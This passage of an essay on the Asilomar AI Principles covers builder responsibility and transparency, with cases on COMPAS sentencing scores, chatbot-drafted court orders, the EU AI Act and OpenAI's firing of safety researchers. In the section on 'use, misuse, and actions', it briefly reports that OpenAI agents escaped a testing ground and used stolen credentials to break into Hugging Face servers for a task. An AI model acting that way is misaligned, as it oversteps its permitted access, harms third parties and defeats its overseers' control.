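An interviewee in Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault* thought that the judge was probably not competent to assess the scores, because judges and lawyers seldom have scientific training. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's remedy was to warn judges in writing that, among other things, the formula was secret and, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported, that there were concerns about race and nobody had calibrated the program for Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads these warnings knows that a score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant. The interviewee also called the ruling "the law of the land"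 because the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but such a refusal sets no national precedent.

### Readable models and added explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people should stop making high-stakes decisions with black boxes and explaining them afterwards. A common way to explain a black box is to build a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin pointed out that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two match in 90% of cases, one defendant in ten receives an explanation of a decision that the black box did not make. Even when they agree, they may have relied on different facts.

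Rudin preferred models that people can read directly. One example in the article is a rule that predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On the Florida data, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could apply it by hand and find any mistake.

The usual reply is that readable models cannot match black boxes at every task, especially those involving images or language, so insisting on them would lead to more wrong decisions. Defenders of added explanations also say that an approximate explanation can still expose an error, and that judges' accounts of their own reasoning are also approximate. These replies are weak for risk scores, which depend on a short list of facts such as age and criminal record. But a readable rule can still be unfair. Rudin's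 example rule treats young men as more dangerous than young women, and Loomis complained, among other things, that COMPAS took sex into account.

### When a judge drafts with a chatbot

Nobody has a readable model that can draft a court order. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Neals's opinion included invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases, and Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the lawsuit. Wingate at first called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain further. In October both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, and both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

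The judge in Loomis's case lacked the information to check the scores. In these cases the errors were easy to check, and lawyers spotted them within weeks. The judges were competent to audit the drafts but did not do so before release. Principle 8 would not clearly have prevented this, because it requires an explanation that someone can audit but does not require anyone to audit it.

It is also unclear what the explanation would be. A court order consists largely of reasons, but if a chatbot wrote them, they may not be the ones that persuaded the judge. Readers can check the cases a draft cites much more easily than they can notice a case the chatbot left out. The danger is smaller if the judge decides first and uses the chatbot only to tidy the prose.

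Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It excludes purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, so its scope is narrower than the "any involvement" covered by Principle 8. A drafting tool sold to courts for legal reasoning would probably be high-risk, but a general chatbot that a clerk uses without telling anyone might not be, because its provider did not intend it for judges.

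Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, here the court, must provide them, whereas Principle 8 does not specify who must explain. Under such a rule, Loomis could have asked how the scores contributed to the refusal of probation, but perhaps not how Northpointe calculated them. Principle 8 also requires that the explanation be auditable, which Article 86 does not itself require. The right will probably have little effect until the Act's delayed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

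### Hibbard's objection

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, called Principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" and refused to sign the list. He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He argued that many of these systems' actions will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. If so, Principle 7 has a serious gap, because people have to notice a harm before they can ask why it happened. His main example was persuasion. Advertisers already pay for free internet services in return for placing messages in them, and a machine that has been someone's constant companion since childhood could shift their opinions without their knowledge.

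One objection is that publishing the means would teach bad people to build dangerous AI. Hibbard replied that respectable companies also hide wrongdoing in secret software, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests, and that governments could detect secret AI projects by their heavy use of computing power and their need for data about the world. He argued that better algorithms alone put a competitor only about a year ahead. Another objection is that companies and countries would lose their competitive edge. Hibbard answered that the stakes for humanity outweighed that loss.

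The reply about misuse depends on what "means" includes. If developers had to publish the trained model, a criminal could run a copy without gathering the data or doing the training, and would be much harder to detect. Publishing only a general description would be less risky, but the public could not check whether it was true. Volkswagen, for example, could have published a false description. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. Publishing only a system's purpose would be safer than publishing its means. It could still help a parent decide whether to give a child a talking companion funded by advertisers, provided that an independent auditor had confirmed the stated purpose.

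## The responsibility of designers and builders

Principle 9 is about the people who make AI systems. Guruduth Banavar, then a vice-president of IBM Research, called it a "meta-level principle" in Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017) and wanted AI developers to take it more seriously. He did not explain the phrase, but it fits, because the other principles have no effect unless someone carries them out. Principle 6, for instance, does not specify who decides whether a safety test is feasible. Principle 9 at least implies that the people who could run the test have a duty to say honestly whether it is feasible.

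### Four kinds of responsibility

People use "responsible" in several senses, and in the Tempe crash different senses applied to different people. Uber's engineers were responsible in the sense that they helped to cause the death, since the car might have braked in time if their software had kept track of the pedestrian's earlier positions. The operator was responsible in the sense that her role gave her a duty to watch the road on every trip, including the safe ones.

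Blame requires more than either of these. If an engineer had warned about jaywalkers and a manager had ignored the warning, the engineer would have helped build the car but would deserve little blame for the crash. Legal liability is a separate matter, because it depends on what the law holds people responsible for. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

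Principle 9 mainly asserts that designers and builders have a duty because of their role. They have a responsibility "to shape" the moral implications of their systems, which they can only do before or during the systems' use. "Stakeholders" is a weaker word than "responsibility", since people who live beside an airport have a stake in its noise without having a duty to reduce it. The principle does not mention blame, though people who neglect a duty usually deserve some. It creates no legal liability, and neither would the variant that uses the word "obligation".

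Lin made a stronger claim to Conn, arguing that scientists and engineers are morally responsible for the outcomes of their products because those outcomes would not have happened without them. That reason is insufficient, because the Tempe crash also would not have happened without the workers who assembled the Volvo, and hardly anyone would hold them morally responsible for it. Blog of the APA (2023) sets out the usual philosophical view that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. So a defence of Principle 9 has to show that builders have enough control and knowledge.

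### "Use, misuse, and actions"

The phrase "use, misuse, and actions" covers three cases. "Use" means using a system for its intended purpose, such as scoring defendants with a program sold to do that. "Misuse" is abuse by someone else, such as a fraudster who clones a woman's voice to ask her parents for money. "Actions" are what the system does itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

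The line between use and misuse can be unclear. The judge in Loomis's case, for example, cited the COMPAS scores despite the warning that came with them. Principle 9 covers both use and misuse, so a builder cannot escape it by arguing over which one occurred.

Holding builders responsible for misuse is the hardest case to defend, because people normally blame whoever chose to do wrong. Havens told Conn about an engineer who had to state on a form whether a robotic product could have a military purpose. The honest answer was yes, but the same is true of a shovel. Nobody could prevent every misuse, so the duty is plausible only if it means taking reasonable precautions against misuse that builders can foresee. For example, a voice-cloning company can ask for proof that the speaker consented, whereas a shovel maker can do nothing comparable.

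Lin suggested that people may judge an AI system's actions more harshly than a person's. People tend not to blame a driver who swerves into another car by reflex. If an AI driver does the same, it seems premeditated, because someone programmed the response or training had already determined it. This argument is convincing if a programmer wrote a rule for swerving, but less so for a neural network, because training can produce a response that nobody thought of and so nobody premeditated.

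### The argument for naming builders

The case for Principle 9 has three premises:

1. Builders' choices shape what a system can do.
2. Builders often know the system's risks better than anyone else.
3. People who can influence a danger, and know about it, have a responsibility to reduce it.

Together they imply that builders have a responsibility to reduce the dangers of their systems.

Lin defended the first premise by rejecting the view that technology is neutral. He gave the example of health apps that failed to track women's periods because the men who programmed them had not thought of it. The fault was in the design, not in any misuse by users. Greene likewise told Conn that people who make very powerful tools cannot leave it to others to decide whether the tools do good or harm.

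Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, supported the second premise with a story in Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017). At a data science conference, a student asked why an undergraduate should care about ethics if the responsibility lay with an employer such as Google. The speaker replied that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows exactly what is in it. He showed the audience software for electronically controlled cars that was full of safety risks, and said that only its builder had known about them. The story is second-hand and Selman did not name the product, so it does not show how common such cases are. The Tempe case is better documented, and a pedestrian there could not have known that Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers.

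Greene valued Principle 9 because it counters diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person in a chain to treat preventing harm as someone else's job. In his example, engineers say their job is to make the system work, and managers say theirs is to meet quarterly targets. Managers leave safety to lawmakers, who leave it to a commission. The commission is full of people from corporations whose interests may differ from the public's.

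In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could. Students heard someone over an intercom who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could. The experiment did not study companies, but it points to a weakness in Principle 9, which names a large group rather than a person. In a firm with a thousand engineers, each can assume that another will report a danger. A firm that took the principle seriously would give particular people the duty to report dangers and the authority to delay a release.

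### Engineers under orders

Havens liked the phrase "stakeholders in the moral implications" but doubted that engineers have enough control. Managers often hand them blueprints and tell them to build the product so the company can meet its quarterly numbers. An engineer with moral reservations can then "either whistleblow or quit". Havens therefore wanted the principle to also name organisations and manufacturers, and to place responsibility on shareholders.

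Conn raised the example of the Manhattan Project, where many workers did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs. Havens thought it would be a "cop-out" for a company to say its engineers did not know what they were building. In his view, a company that keeps them ignorant either does not trust them or wants to avoid blame.

The objection is right about many junior engineers, but it is consistent with the argument for Principle 9. If responsibility comes from influence and knowledge, a director who sets the release date has a lot of it, and someone whose pension fund owns a few shares has almost none. "Builders" could already include companies, since people say that Volvo builds cars, but naming companies explicitly would remove the doubt. Naming only companies would not be enough, because employees could then treat safety as the company's job.

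### Systems that their makers cannot predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel in Germany argued that the makers of learning machines lack both control and knowledge. He began with ordinary products. A manual describes what a machine will do in normal operation, so a buyer who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who uses a candle properly is responsible if the house burns down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

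A machine that learns after it is sold changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can describe its behaviour. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Neither the parents nor Sony told it to gallop. Some systems learn by trial and error where they work, so their errors are part of how they learn rather than defects. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and concluded that society faces a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm because nobody has enough control over the machines.

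But a maker can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing the particular one. Although Sony could not have predicted the gallop, it could have foreseen that a robot experimenting with its gait might hit someone, and limited its speed. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote, where he wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings. He added that there might be no safer system to sell instead.

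Another of Matthias's examples supports holding designers responsible. Researchers designed a lung cancer diagnosis program to miss very few cancers, and took less care to avoid false alarms. Matthias argued that the programmer had done everything possible and so could not justly be held responsible for the false alarms. But the programmer had decided which errors patients would suffer, which is a clear case of shaping a system's moral implications.

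Matthias was also asking whom to hold responsible after a harm, whereas Principle 9 is mainly about what to do beforehand. Builders who cannot predict how a system will behave have more reason to test it, restrict it and watch it in use. Some of the gap remains, because a system may hurt someone even if its builder takes every reasonable precaution. Nobody would then deserve blame, but the victim could still receive compensation through insurance or the legal presumptions described in the previous section.

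### The public's say

Knowing the most about a danger does not entitle someone to decide how much of it others should accept. Andrew Maynard, who studied risk at Arizona State University, and Jack Stilgoe, who studied science policy at University College London, discussed this problem in the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). They were talking about new technology in general, not Principle 9. Maynard said that companies tend to define risk in ways that benefit them. He had met technologists who worried about AI but were convinced they could solve the problems without telling anyone, and who feared the public would obstruct their research.

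Stilgoe said that scientists who meet to assess a risk usually frame it so that the solution is technical. In discussions of superintelligence, he said, the answer is normally "more AI not less AI". He wanted to treat the direction of technology as a political question and stop leaving control of it to "just the innovators".

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, applied a similar criticism to the Asilomar Principles. They compared the 2017 conference with a 1975 meeting at the same site, where biologists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering. Stilgoe pointed out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers whom the guidelines would govern had set the 1975 agenda. Blue and Hogan argued that FLI repeated this mistake by inviting its own experts and leaving out prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender.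 They also quoted a warning from Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, that it would be "too late" for scientists to lead in this way once corporate researchers dominated a field.

This criticism is strong against how FLI produced the principles but weaker against the text of Principle 9, which does not make builders the only stakeholders, although it gives nobody else a role. Outsiders can miss dangers too. In the podcast, Stilgoe called Tempe "an easy case" for self-driving cars, partly because "pedestrians behave themselves" there. Less than four months later, Uber's car killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. A better argument for giving the public a say is that people who bear a risk have a right to help decide whether to take it.

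### Whether a voluntary principle changes conduct

Schneider told Conn that the difficulty would be getting people to "internalize" the principles and look beyond their self-interest. When discussing companies that cut corners on safety, she said that AI needs something similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines before they go on sale.

Lin compared AI with professions such as medicine and law, which require training and have codes of ethics. Anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, so no professional body can take away the licence of a programmer who ignores Principle 9. He thought norms "much better than nothing", but predicted "a rough ride" if they were the main defence.

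Blue and Hogan supported these doubts by citing Google's firing of two AI ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, as proof that well-meaning principles do not transform a company's practices. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential documents. These disputed departures show that a principle gives employees little protection when their employer disagrees about what it requires, but two cases at one company cannot show that principles never influence anyone.

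### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI gave no further details.

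Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three set out their case to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and rely on outside experts to address them. The three feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to do.

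If OpenAI is right, the case does not count against it under Principle 9. A responsibility to reduce danger does not entitle employees to share whatever they like, and details of a break-in could help another attacker. If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs for following the principle. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI did not identify the information or explain how the researchers had allegedly mishandled it.

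Havens's choice between quitting and whistleblowing was too narrow if, as the researchers say, they were fired without doing either. Employees can also act together. The letter mentions Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees, and a company would find it much harder to dismiss 394 people than three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

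### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) in February 2026 was about "use". The Department wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

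Anthropic argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to control them. It said it had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but that the Department had not accepted.

The Department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier dictating terms for military decisions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, did not believe the denials. He said in the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act* that the administration wanted to spy on Americans without a warrant and let AI make life-and-death decisions.

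Anthropic's position on weapons fits Principle 9 well, because the company was using its knowledge of its models to prevent a dangerous use. But the Department had a point, similar to Stilgoe's, that voters did not choose Anthropic to set military policy. The Department's promise to stay within the law is less reassuring about surveillance, because a law that allows officials to acquire each piece of data separately may also allow them to combine the pieces.

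In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the two limits, but said that people's safety and rights should not depend on the rules a company sets for itself. He called on lawmakers to write the limits into law, and wanted the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

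Tegmark's point applies to any safeguard that relies on builders. A company's refusal covers only its own systems, so a customer can look for a less scrupulous supplier, and the company can change its mind. A law would bind every supplier and the Department, and elected representatives would have to vote for it. Lawmakers would still need builders to tell them what the systems can do and how often they fail, which is hard if employees are afraid to talk to outsiders.
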